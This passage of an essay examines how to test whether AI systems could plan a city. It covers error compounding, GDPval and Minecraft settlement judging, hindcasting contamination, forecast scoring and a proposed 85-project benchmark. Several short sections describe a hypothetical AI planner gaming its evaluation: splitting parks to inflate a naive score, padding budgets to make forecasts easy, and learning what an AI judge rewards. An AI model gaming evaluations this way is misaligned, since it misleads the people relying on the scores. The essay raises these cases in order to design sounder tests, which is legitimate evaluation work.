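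Real teams check their work, so the next table shows what happens if the planner finds and repairs a share of its errors before they affect the next step.

| Errors repaired in time | Errors left per step | Chance that all 200 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
| Half | 0.5% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 98% |

Checking matters more than raw skill in long projects. A planner that is right 99% of the time and catches nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time but never checks. A computer can often test code or check a step of a formal proof within minutes, so agents can fix many mistakes before they affect later steps. Success in software or mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that agents could plan a city than the size of those projects suggests.

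Errors in a city plan take much longer to show. An engineer can check at once that a pipe is wide enough for the forecast demand, but can't tell whether the forecast was right until the district is finished. Suppose that 180 of the 200 steps allow quick checks that catch 90% of errors, while errors in the other 20 show up too late to fix. The chance of success falls from 82% to 0.999¹⁸⁰ × 0.99²⁰, or about 68%, and those 20 steps carry a greater risk of failure than the other 180 combined.

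The calculation overstates the difficulty in one respect, since most errors in a real project don't ruin it. With 200 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the planner makes two errors on average, and a human team would usually pay to fix them and finish late. Such repairs account for part of the overruns Flyvbjerg reported. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because errors are not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Asking the same model again, or having it check its own work, won't help with the tasks it always fails. A planner needs checks from different models, from simulations and from people who know the site.

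Slow feedback is a problem for human planners too, and their forecasts have hardly improved in 70 years. An AI system could have an advantage because it can study the records of thousands of finished projects, more than any planner sees in a career. But developers train agents mostly on work that a computer can grade quickly, and the 20 steps that matter most include little such work.

Progress in AI agents makes Premise 5 plausible for the documents and calculations in a long project, especially those that another program can check. There is much less evidence that agents can recognize several years into a project that an early assumption was wrong, and decide how much of the plan to abandon.

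The planner's operators would also replace its model many times during a project as long as Kiruna's, since a leading model now stays the best for only a few months. When staff leave a human planning office, their successors can rely on files and on colleagues who remember. A new model would have only the files, so each decision would need a written reason, a list of the facts behind it and a note of what would justify changing it. In Kiruna, such a record would have linked every street in the new centre to the ground damage forecast, which LKAB revised in 2025.

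## How to grade a plan that takes years to carry out

Suppose an AI system and a human planning office each draw up a plan for the same district in 2027. The council builds one and learns in about 2040 whether people use the tram and whether the budget held, but never how the other plan would have turned out. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, so the result will be of little use for judging the AI systems of 2040. Brooks accepted that people might need years to judge his services logistics planner, but a benchmark for current models has to produce a score within months.

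Testers therefore have to grade something available sooner, such as experts' opinions of the plan or the accuracy of its early forecasts. Whether such a grade reflects good planning depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A spelling test, for example, can give very consistent scores and still have low construct validity as a test of writing ability.

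Many AI benchmarks have this weakness. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) objected to treating a few popular datasets, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet, as measures of general ability. Any finite set of tasks reflects the choices of the people who assembled it. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many had vague or disputed definitions of the ability being tested, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

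Testing a complete job avoids some of these problems. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) argue in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* that researchers master any well-defined problem with a clear metric, often sooner than people expect, without coming any closer to AGI. When they wrote, leading models scored below 10% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. OpenAI now reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Perez-Cruz and Shin would rather test whole tasks, where a system must notice and recover from its own mistakes. A city plan is a whole task, but testers still need a way to score it, and a system can exploit a weak scoring method as easily on a large task as on a small one.

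### Blind comparison by experts

The most direct method is to give experts the brief and two unlabelled plans, one by a human team and one by an AI system, and ask which is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, uses this method on smaller jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a drawing. The average task takes 8.6 hours and is worth $391 at median wages, though the longest takes 605 hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's.

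In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI's later *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only a rating from a derived test, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the September announcement left GDPval out.

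Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks as GDPval but compares models with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top rating, 1,866, on a scale that sets one DeepSeek model at 1,600. Under the usual Elo formula, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of the time. But no point on the scale represents a human professional. A test of whether AI plans as well as people do has to include human plans.

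GDPval also tests models under much easier conditions than planning a town would. The requests are precise, the model gets one attempt, and the tasks exclude communication between people and extensive tacit knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) criticize GDPval in *GDPx* for using tasks written before agents were in common use. The best model scores 12% on their harder benchmark.

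Models score similarly low on AA-Briefcase, a test with longer projects. It sets multi-week assignments with facts scattered across thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A judge who reads a plan quickly is likely to miss the same kind of detail.

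### Judging towns in Minecraft

Experts have been judging whole computer-designed settlements since 2018 in Minecraft, a video game made of blocks. Entrants in the Generative Design in Minecraft competition write programs that build a town on a map they haven't seen. *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when eight judges walked through the towns that four programs had built on three maps. The judges, who included architects, urbanists and game designers, scored each program from 0 to 10 on how well its towns suited the terrain, how well they worked, how they looked and whether they seemed to have a history.

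A score of 5 meant the work of an untrained person. Scores from 6 to 9 meant expert work, such as a group of city planners and architects might produce in a year, and 10 meant superhuman work. The winner averaged 4.38. *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) describes a later program that scored 6.83 for its sense of history and 7.08 for its looks.

Those later scores, taken literally, put the program level with a team of professionals, but the judges in the first year saw only the programs' towns and had to imagine what a team of planners would have built. A judge who expects little of human planners will give a program a high score. Comparing each AI plan with a real human plan for the same site removes that guesswork.

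Some mistakes in Minecraft are easy to spot. MIT Technology Review's *AI planners in Minecraft could help machines design better cities* (2020) describes houses buried up to their eaves in sand because the program sank each building until it hit rock. Another program levelled land well on open plains but paved over an entire small island. An equally serious mistake in a 400-page plan might be harder to spot, such as one wrong height in a table of sewer levels.

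### How a plan can please judges without being good

Presentation influences experts even when they try to judge content. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work, including the layout of each page, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect fewer real errors, but much of the instruction concerned fonts, cut-off text and badly drawn slides. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on appearance, while GPT-5's main strength was accuracy.

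The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Testers can reduce such clues by having an editor put every plan into the same template.

A win rate also treats all losses alike, so a system that wins nine comparisons in ten has an excellent win rate even if its tenth plan would flood a neighbourhood. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of these losing responses bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use.

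### How far judges agree

Two experts who compared the same GDPval work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, an AI model trained to imitate the experts, agreed with them 66% of the time. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a set of finance and law questions, reports higher agreement, 79.6% between two experts and 80.2% between an AI judge and experts. Its judges checked each answer against a list of specific criteria, which is easier than deciding which of two large pieces of work is better overall. In the first Minecraft competition, the judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.51, yet seven of the eight judges chose the same winner.

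These figures suggest using several judges, though none comes from documents as long as a city plan. Suppose that one plan in each pair really is better, and that every judge has the same chance of recognising it and makes mistakes independently. Agreement of 71% then implies that a single judge is right about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71. A majority of three judges would be right 92% of the time, and a majority of five 96%.

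Real judges' mistakes are correlated. Five architects may all admire the same elegant street layout and overlook the same drainage problem, so a panel should include people from different professions. An AI judge is cheap enough to run on every page, but a developer could train its planner on the judge's verdicts, and the planner might then learn what that judge scores highly.

Grading the plan would also take a long time. GDPval's experts needed an average of 109 minutes to grade work that takes a professional 404 minutes to produce, or about 27% of the time. At that rate, each judge would need about four years to grade a plan that took 15 person-years to produce. Testers can divide the reading, with an engineer checking the drains and a lawyer checking the permits, but then the judges may miss contradictions between the two.

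### Program evaluators

A program evaluator, such as CityPlanner's, checks plans against the rules its programmers wrote. Writing the evaluator takes the most work, because specialists have to describe a town's pipes, budget and bylaws in code. After that, each check takes almost no effort, and the software can examine thousands of plans.

A planner can easily get a high score if the formula is naive. For example, suppose an evaluator awards one point for every 100 homes within 500 metres of a park. A single two-hectare park that serves 3,000 homes earns 30 points. If the planner instead splits those two hectares into 40 patches of 500 square metres across the district, they might serve 9,000 homes and earn 90 points, but every patch would be too small for a game of football. A minimum park size would prevent this, but the planner could then make every park exactly the minimum size.

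Salge and colleagues set no formula for scoring the Minecraft towns because they expected entrants to optimise for it. They also doubted that anyone had found a reasonable one. Measuring how varied the blocks are would not work, for instance, because a good town is neither perfectly regular nor random. Five years after the competition began, *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* still found no satisfactory formal criteria for such towns, and real towns have far more to measure.

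Evaluators work better for rejecting plans than for ranking them. A legal test that Artificial Analysis runs gives no credit to work that contains a material invented claim, even if it meets every other criterion. A city-scale test could likewise reject any plan with an invented regulation, a gravity sewer that runs uphill or a school that opens after the families arrive. The planner may use its own checking software while it works, but the testers should keep theirs secret. Otherwise the planner can keep submitting changes until the testers' software finds no faults, even if some remain.

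### Hindcasting

Hindcasting tests a planner on a finished project using only what was known before the project began. For Kiruna, the planner would receive the maps, surveys and laws of 2004, and testers would compare its forecasts with what happened over the next two decades. This is much cheaper than commissioning new human plans, because the human plan and its result already exist. Most of the cost is in assembling the archive.

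The method has a serious flaw when used to test language models, because their training data may include the project's outcome. A model that knows about Kiruna could place the new centre three kilometres to the east, warn that the ore body might be larger than expected and set aside extra money in the budget. It would appear to forecast well even if it had only recalled what happened. The recall need not be deliberate, and testers who tell the model to ignore everything after 2004 can't check that it has.

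An example from computer security suggests how much memory of past cases could raise a score. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws but 39% when the testers rebuilt the test without historical flaws. The new flaws may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

Testers have several partial remedies:

- They can use projects that finished after the model's training ended. The model may still have read the plans and early progress reports, but not the final bill.
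- They can look for obscure projects whose records exist only on paper. Small projects are easier to find than large ones, since newspapers rarely ignore a town that moves.
- They can change the names and dates. This is weak protection, given that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure.
- They can ask the model beforehand what happened, and drop any project it knows about. A model may nevertheless use knowledge that it fails to recall when asked directly.

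The choice of documents in the archive can also reveal the answer. An archivist who knows that an oil tank delayed construction is more likely to include the file that mentions it. Giving the planner 200 documents instead of 20,000 also does much of its searching for it.

Even with complete records, hindcasting is a better test of forecasts than of designs. If the planner proposes a different site for the town centre, no record shows how well that site would have worked. Scoring the design by how closely it matches what was built would penalize the planner for improving on it.

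### Scoring the plan's own forecasts

A city plan contains many implicit forecasts about costs, dates and passenger numbers, and testers can require the planner to attach probabilities to them. The planner can't have read about the outcomes, because they haven't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave this as a reason for launching tournaments that compare AI forecasters with the best human ones.

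The usual measure is the Brier score, the same average squared error that could score predictions of planning appeals. Lower is better. In this invented example, an AI system and a human team make forecasts about the first year of a tram project:

| Forecast | Outcome | AI system | Squared error | Human team | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council adopts the plan by June | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
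| The lowest bid is within the budget | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Fewer than 50 people object | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Trial pits find no polluted soil | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.19 | | 0.10 |

The AI system did better on three of the four forecasts, but its overconfidence about the bid gave it the worse score overall.

Under this rule, a planner that exaggerates its confidence can expect a worse (higher) score. If it believes an event has a 70% chance and states 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 90% instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

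The method costs little, and testers can check forecasts about bids, objections and trial pits within months. However, a planner could score well by making its plan easy to predict. If it budgets £2 billion for a £1 billion tram, it will almost certainly stay within budget. A planner that also chooses what to forecast can fill the list with near certainties. Testers should therefore set the questions themselves and ask every planner the same ones.

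Forecasts about a plan can't be checked if nobody builds it. One solution is to have the AI system and the human team both forecast the effects of a third plan, which a real council has already decided to carry out. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures how well the AI system and the team understand somebody else's project, not whether they can design a good one. The important effects, such as where people live 20 years later, would still take too long to measure. Human forecasts of cost have a poor record, so beating them would be useful, but it wouldn't make the AI system a better planner overall.

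### Staged field trials

The only way to see whether a plan works is to carry out some of it. A council could first have an AI system plan alongside its staff, without acting on the system's plans. It could then let the system make changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new bus route or temporary bike lanes, and later give it a single block to redesign. If the council has 20 similar streets, it could choose ten at random for the AI system and give the rest to its staff. Differences in traffic, accidents or shop takings would then be unlikely to arise because one side got easier streets.

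England's trials of the AI tool for household planning applications are also expanding in stages, but each application covers only one extension or loft. Trials of street plans need construction money, insurance and professionals who will sign the drawings, and even then the results take a year or more.

An AI system could do well in such a trial because people quietly correct its work. An engineer who sees that a kerb blocks a drain will move the kerb, so the council has to record every correction. Residents might also use a new street more at first because it is new. The main limitation is that a trial on ten separate streets doesn't test whether the system can coordinate hundreds of pieces that affect each other. A council can find that out only by letting the system plan a whole district, which would be hard to undo.

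### How many projects

Blind comparison is the only one of these methods that directly measures whether complete AI plans are as good as human ones, and can do so within months. Its result means little if it comes from one or two towns. Suppose judges would prefer the AI system's plan 65% of the time over a very large number of projects. Testers want to distinguish this from 50%, the rate for a system exactly as good as the teams. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of projects is

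n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

This calculation assumes that judges choose the AI plan 65% of the time. If instead the AI plan really is better 65% of the time, judges' mistakes push the rate at which they choose it towards 50%. With one judge who is right 82% of the time, that rate falls to about 60%, and the test needs about 205 projects. With five judges, it needs about 100, so adding judges is far cheaper than adding projects.

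The projects also have to be independent. Eighty-five districts of one city share the same soil, laws and council, so a system that misunderstands the soil could fail in all of them because of that one mistake.

Each project needs at least one human plan for comparison. GDPval's averages work out at about $45 an hour, which gives the following wage bills:

| Size of each human plan | Hours | One plan | 85 plans |
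|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people for 12 weeks | 3,840 | $170,000 | $15 million |
| 30 people for six months | 30,000 | $1.4 million | $115 million |
| 30 people for a year | 60,000 | $2.7 million | $230 million |
| 40 people for five years | 400,000 | $18 million | $1.5 billion |

The two middle rows use Yong and colleagues' estimate for a project in Greenwich Village. All the figures are too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues used median wages even though their experts were unusually experienced, and because the figures leave out what a planning office pays for rent, software and surveys.

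The choice of people matters as much as their number. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave the same accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, better than any of the accountants, but a model that scored 60% could have looked brilliant or poor depending on which accountant it was compared with. The same problem arises when a test compares a model with a single human team.

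### A specification

Full-size plans are too expensive to commission 85 times, so the following test uses small districts and a 12-week period. Testers could change these proposed numbers.

- Brief. A real council writes two pages about a district of 500 to 1,000 homes that it intends to change, with a budget and a deadline. The planner must deliver a land-use plan, utilities, phasing, costs, compensation and a list of permits with the evidence for each. The brief leaves out several serious problems that a careful planner could find in the files.
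- Data. The AI system and the human team receive the same maps, laws and municipal records. The testers hold back the soil and pipe records, and each planner pays for surveys from a fixed allowance.
- Tools. Both may use the internet, simulators, solvers and drawing software. The AI system may run as many copies as it likes, as long as the computing bill stays below the human team's pay.
- Questions. Both may send typed questions to council officials and to a panel of residents. In week 4 they present at least three options, and the council chooses one for them to complete.
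- Human teams. A different team of eight works on each project. The testers pay $90 an hour, about twice GDPval's average, plus a bonus if the judges prefer the team's plan. On 20 of the projects a second team also makes a plan, which shows how often judges disagree about two human plans.
- Novelty. The developer must fix the model before the testers choose the projects. No town has published a plan for its district, no town supplies more than three projects, and the testers use each project once.
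- Surprises. In week 6 both receive bad news, such as a 15% budget cut or a survey that enlarges the area at risk of subsidence. In week 9 two people leave the human team and two others replace them, while the AI system has to continue in a new session with only its files.
- Judges. Each project has five judges, among them a planner, an engineer, a lawyer and a cost estimator. An editor first puts both plans into a common format. Each judge has 80 hours, may question both planners in writing, and votes for one plan. The judges also guess which plan came from the AI system, so that the testers can check whether the comparison was really blind.
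- Automatic loss. A plan that would be dangerous, breaks a fixed legal rule or cites an invented source loses, unless the other plan does too.
- Forecasts. Both give probabilities for 30 events in the town over the next year that don't depend on whose plan the council follows. The testers publish these Brier scores separately.
- Pass mark. The AI system matches the teams if it wins at least 40 of the 85 projects, and beats them if it wins at least 53.

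Some of these rules have precedents. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes problems that the client never raises. In one case, a woman asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly replied that she would qualify for a tax break on either date, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. Similarly, a town that asks only where to put its new school needs to hear that the grant for it is about to expire.

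Using a new set of projects for every test resembles Metaculus' *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, which proposes a yearly event in place of tests that developers can run at any time. One reader of the proposal pointed out that the tasks could still leak, because testers normally send them to a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. The reader suggested that companies agree not to record the tasks. A stricter rule would have the testers run the model on computers they control.

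The two pass marks come from an exact calculation, which is slightly stricter than the approximation above. The chance of reaching 53 wins is less than 2.5% for a system with a true win rate of 50%, as is the chance of reaching 40 for a system with a true rate of 35%. A score of 40 therefore shows that the system is at worst somewhat weaker than the teams. A system with a true rate of 65% would reach 53 wins about 74% of the time, and one exactly as good as the teams would have the same chance of reaching 40.

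Paying teams for 105 human plans at about $346,000 each costs $36 million. The judges add nearly $4 million, for a total of about $40 million before bonuses, surveys and the testers' own work.

### Where this test is weakest

The judges grade a plan without seeing the finished district. Experts can share a mistaken idea of what makes a good city. In the 1950s, a panel of architects might well have preferred Brasília to a design with crowded streets and corner shops. A system that had learned the current taste of planners would win even if that taste was mistaken, and its human opponents would share the judges' mistakes. The one-year forecasts are too short to correct this. The best available check is to return to the towns after ten years and see whether, of the plans that councils built, the judges' favourites turned out better than the rest.

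Twelve weeks is also a short time to test persistence. A budget cut in week 6 tests whether a planner can revise a plan, but not whether it will notice after eight years that an original assumption has become false. A district of 1,000 homes has fewer connections than a town the size of Kiruna, so a system could pass and still lose track of a larger project.

The human teams would probably be weaker than the planning offices they stand for. Each team's eight members would have just met, wouldn't know the town, and would have only 12 weeks to learn about it. The AI system would lack that local knowledge too, but in practice it would be competing with people who have it. Hiring each town's own planners would solve this problem, but they might already have discussed the district with the officials who answer the questions.

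Eighty-five projects are too few to establish safety. Even if the AI system produced no dangerous plans, its true rate of producing them could still be as high as 3.5%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.965⁸⁵) of producing none in 85 projects. A city would want much stronger evidence before it relied on the system's calculations for a dam or a gas main.

Politics is largely missing as well. Dave Amos, an urban planner quoted by MIT Technology Review, made this objection to the first Minecraft winner, arguing that planning requires people to "butt heads" over what to build. Here the panel answers typed questions, so the planner doesn't have to face angry shopkeepers at a public meeting. The council also won't have to defend the option it chooses in week 4 at an election.

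Finally, the test would be slow and expensive to repeat. The testers could store the human plans and compare them with newer models' plans, but only while the projects stay secret, and every council eventually has to publish its plans. Even if nothing leaked, organising the projects, waiting 12 weeks and judging the results would take longer than the best model now stays in the lead.

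## What passing or failing would show about general intelligence

Suppose an AI system wins 55 of the 85 projects, enough to beat the human teams. Testers could conclude that it is an AGI only if passing is sufficient for AGI, meaning that only a general intelligence could pass. Now suppose another system wins only 20. Testers could conclude that it is not an AGI only if passing is necessary for AGI, meaning that every general intelligence could pass. A test can meet one condition without the other. For example, being able to count is necessary for being an accountant but not sufficient.

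### Could only a general system pass?

The argument that passing is sufficient runs:

1. To plan a district, a system has to read soil surveys, interpret laws, estimate costs, work out what residents haven't said, and revise everything after bad news.
2. These abilities have so little in common that a system with all of them must be general.
3. The testers choose new towns and keep the surprises secret, so developers can't prepare an answer to each one.
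4. Therefore, only a general system could pass.

The second premise is the weakest. All these abilities serve one kind of work, and a system might have them and still be unable to learn a card game or follow the plot of a film. This sort of inference has been wrong before. In a comment on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalls expecting that any system with the range of a GPT model could also do everything else people do on a computer. Instead, the models could analyse differential equations better than most maths graduates but couldn't reliably cite a reference.

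*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, raises the same doubt about five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as a test. The tasks include understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Failing some of them may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is one.

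### A pipeline of planning tools

Suppose a company spends five years building a city planner out of specialised parts. One program designs drains, another checks English planning law, and a third estimates costs from a library of past projects. A language model passes results between them. Handoff's similarly built estimating system has already outscored professional estimators at counting materials, so this planner might pass the test.

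If a model passed, much of the credit would belong to the engineers who built its harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. An experiment with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much a harness can contribute. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

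François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, bans harnesses that developers built for it or that contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general-purpose settings available to every customer. A city-scale test could use a similar rule, allowing drainage simulators that any engineer can buy and banning software that the AI's developer wrote for the test.

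That rule would suit researchers better than councils, because a council that needs a good plan has no reason to care who deserves credit for it. To test for generality, testers could let the pipeline compete and then give it, unchanged, a different job of similar size, such as merging two hospitals. Its drainage and planning-law programs would be almost useless for that job.

### A model that adapts known plans

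A second system has read thousands of published plans. It finds the one closest to the new district and changes the details. Professional planners do much the same, though it may sound like cheating. As the reader of Brooks's essay pointed out, people perform best when they follow practices refined over many projects.

Adapting old plans becomes a problem when a town needs a combination of features that none of them contains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a similar problem on a smaller scale, in a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move because the game used common mechanics. It scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

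A system can have this weakness and still have a high overall win rate. Suppose 50 of the 85 districts are conventional and 35 are unusual, and a system wins 36 of the conventional ones but only 8 of the unusual ones. Its 44 wins are more than the 40 needed to match the human teams, yet it lost more than three quarters of the unusual districts. Experts could rate how unusual each district is before the planners start, and the testers could then report separate win rates for conventional and unusual districts. If the system does equally well on both, its borrowing from old plans is no reason to doubt its ability.

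### A thousand copies working as a firm

The third system is a single model running as a thousand copies, organised like a firm. Some copies design streets, others look for mistakes, and a few coordinate the rest. If the system wins, that doesn't show that any single copy could plan a district, just as a planning office's success doesn't show that any one employee could.

The firm as a whole might still qualify as AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. On that principle, the firm could qualify whether its ability to plan lies in one model or arises from a thousand copies sending each other messages, as long as it could also do the work of other organisations.

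The firm of model copies has a better chance than the pipeline of doing other kinds of work, because nothing in the copies is specific to cities. Each copy got its role from written instructions, and with new instructions the same copies could administer a hospital. If the model organised the firm itself, it could probably organise another. But if an engineer spent a year working out which copy should check which, the firm depends on that engineer much as the pipeline does.

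Passing is therefore evidence of generality but not proof, and its strength depends on how easily a narrow system could pass. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general. General systems pass 80% of the time and narrow ones 10%. After a pass, the chance that the system is general rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

If companies start building pipelines for the test and narrow systems pass 40% of the time, the same pass raises the chance that a system is AGI to only 33%. The test would become weaker evidence of AGI once developers had a reason to build systems to pass it.

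### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that planning requires a general agent at all. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even superhuman abilities could come from many separate services, each with a bounded task. The report uses engineering design as its example of planning and divides it into stages:

1. A conversational program turns the client's words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description.
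2. Another program translates that description into a technical specification, which the client can refine.
3. The core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them.
4. A shared library stores new designs so that later projects can build on them.
5. Builders carry out designs that survive screening and comparison with rivals, and their experience informs future designs.

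Drexler expects real systems to divide the work further, since designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft. No component has the task of improving itself or pursuing goals for the world at large. People remain involved because finding out what they want is part of designing something for them. The system can offer them several options with different costs, benefits and risks, as a city planner should.

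Drexler argues that a general agent would have to perform all the functions of this collection of parts internally, even if it seems simpler: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." Human organisations already divide design work in roughly the same way as the collection.

Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, extends the idea to large projects, in which competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose between the plans with advice from AI systems, specialised systems carry out tasks within fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plan can change. Drexler points out that human institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood the whole project.

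CityPlanner's cycle of proposing, scoring and revising layouts closely resembles Drexler's third stage, so part of this design already works. The difficulty is catching problems that no single task covers. Every member of a human institution is generally intelligent, so an engineer assigned to the hospital's access road may notice that it crosses a golf club's driving range, which a service that checks only road gradients would miss.

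Drexler answers that a service with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge of the world, as a good translation program does. A road service with such knowledge could report the golf club. But such services would be narrow only in what people ask them to do, and each might be capable of much more. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger against the need for a single agent with its own long-term goals than against the need for general ability.

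The subtitle of Drexler's report describes comprehensive services as a form of general intelligence because they would include a service for developing new services. A collection of services that can plan cities but not develop new services could pass the test without being general in Drexler's sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise rather than aim for generality.

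### Must a general intelligence be able to plan a city?

The case against necessity is short:

1. Most adults are generally intelligent.
2. No adult could plan a district alone as well as a skilled team does.
3. Therefore, a system can be generally intelligent and still fail.

Few people would reject the first premise. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, summarises an article by four academics who accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary but treat humans as the clearest example of it. Even poor planners can be generally intelligent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn fast and flexibly but aren't great long-term planners, partly because their minds are changing so quickly.

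The LessWrong post turns this into a rule that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human. Requiring an AGI to do anything that any human can do on a computer sounds modest, but it means matching Einstein at physics. The post proposes a lower scale:

- Baby AGI solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average.
- Weak AGI reasons as well as the average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory.
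- Strong AGI does everything the average person can do on a computer.

In the post's terms, a superintelligence is anything that matches the best humans at everything. Even a strong AGI would presumably fail the city-scale test, because the average person can't design a sewer. The reader of Brooks's essay reached a similar conclusion about the dialysis ward.

One commenter argued, contrary to the post's title, that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. In this view, people worried about AGI because of what it might do to the world, and most individuals can't do most of the important things humanity does. The dispute is partly about a word, but it shows that people use "AGI" for two different achievements, matching a person and replacing an organisation.

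If a system matches one person, its owner can run 30 copies, and the test allows this. But 30 copies of a system that only matches an ordinary adult would lose to a professional planning office, as would 30 well-educated people with no training in law or engineering. Another commenter on the post suggests comparing AI with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. A month is enough to learn chess reasonably well but not to become a structural engineer.

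What failure shows therefore depends on which kind of AGI the observer has in mind:

- An ordinary adult. Failing shows almost nothing, because ordinary adults would fail as well.
- A trained professional in any field. Copies of such a system could fill every post on the team. If they still lost, they would probably lack something that human colleagues have, such as the ability to notice when one person's work upsets another's.
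- A whole organisation. Failing shows directly that the system can't yet replace this one.

For an observer who gave a system a 20% chance of being general, the effect of a failure depends on what "general" means. If it means matching a trained professional, and general systems again pass 80% of the time and narrow ones 10%, a failure cuts the chance to about 5%. If it means matching an ordinary adult, general systems might pass only 5% of the time and narrow ones 1%, so a failure lowers the chance to just over 19%.

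Passing the test does not require superintelligence in the usual sense. Planning a city takes more than any individual can do, but offices of ordinary professionals already do it. A system that matched such an office would be superhuman compared with any one employee, but only as capable as the group.

### How other standards would classify a city planner

Suppose a system beats the planning teams but can't learn a card game, follow a film or help a child with history homework. We could say whether it qualifies as AGI under several other definitions and tests.

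*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from a century of test results, and uses tasks like those in human intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

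| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

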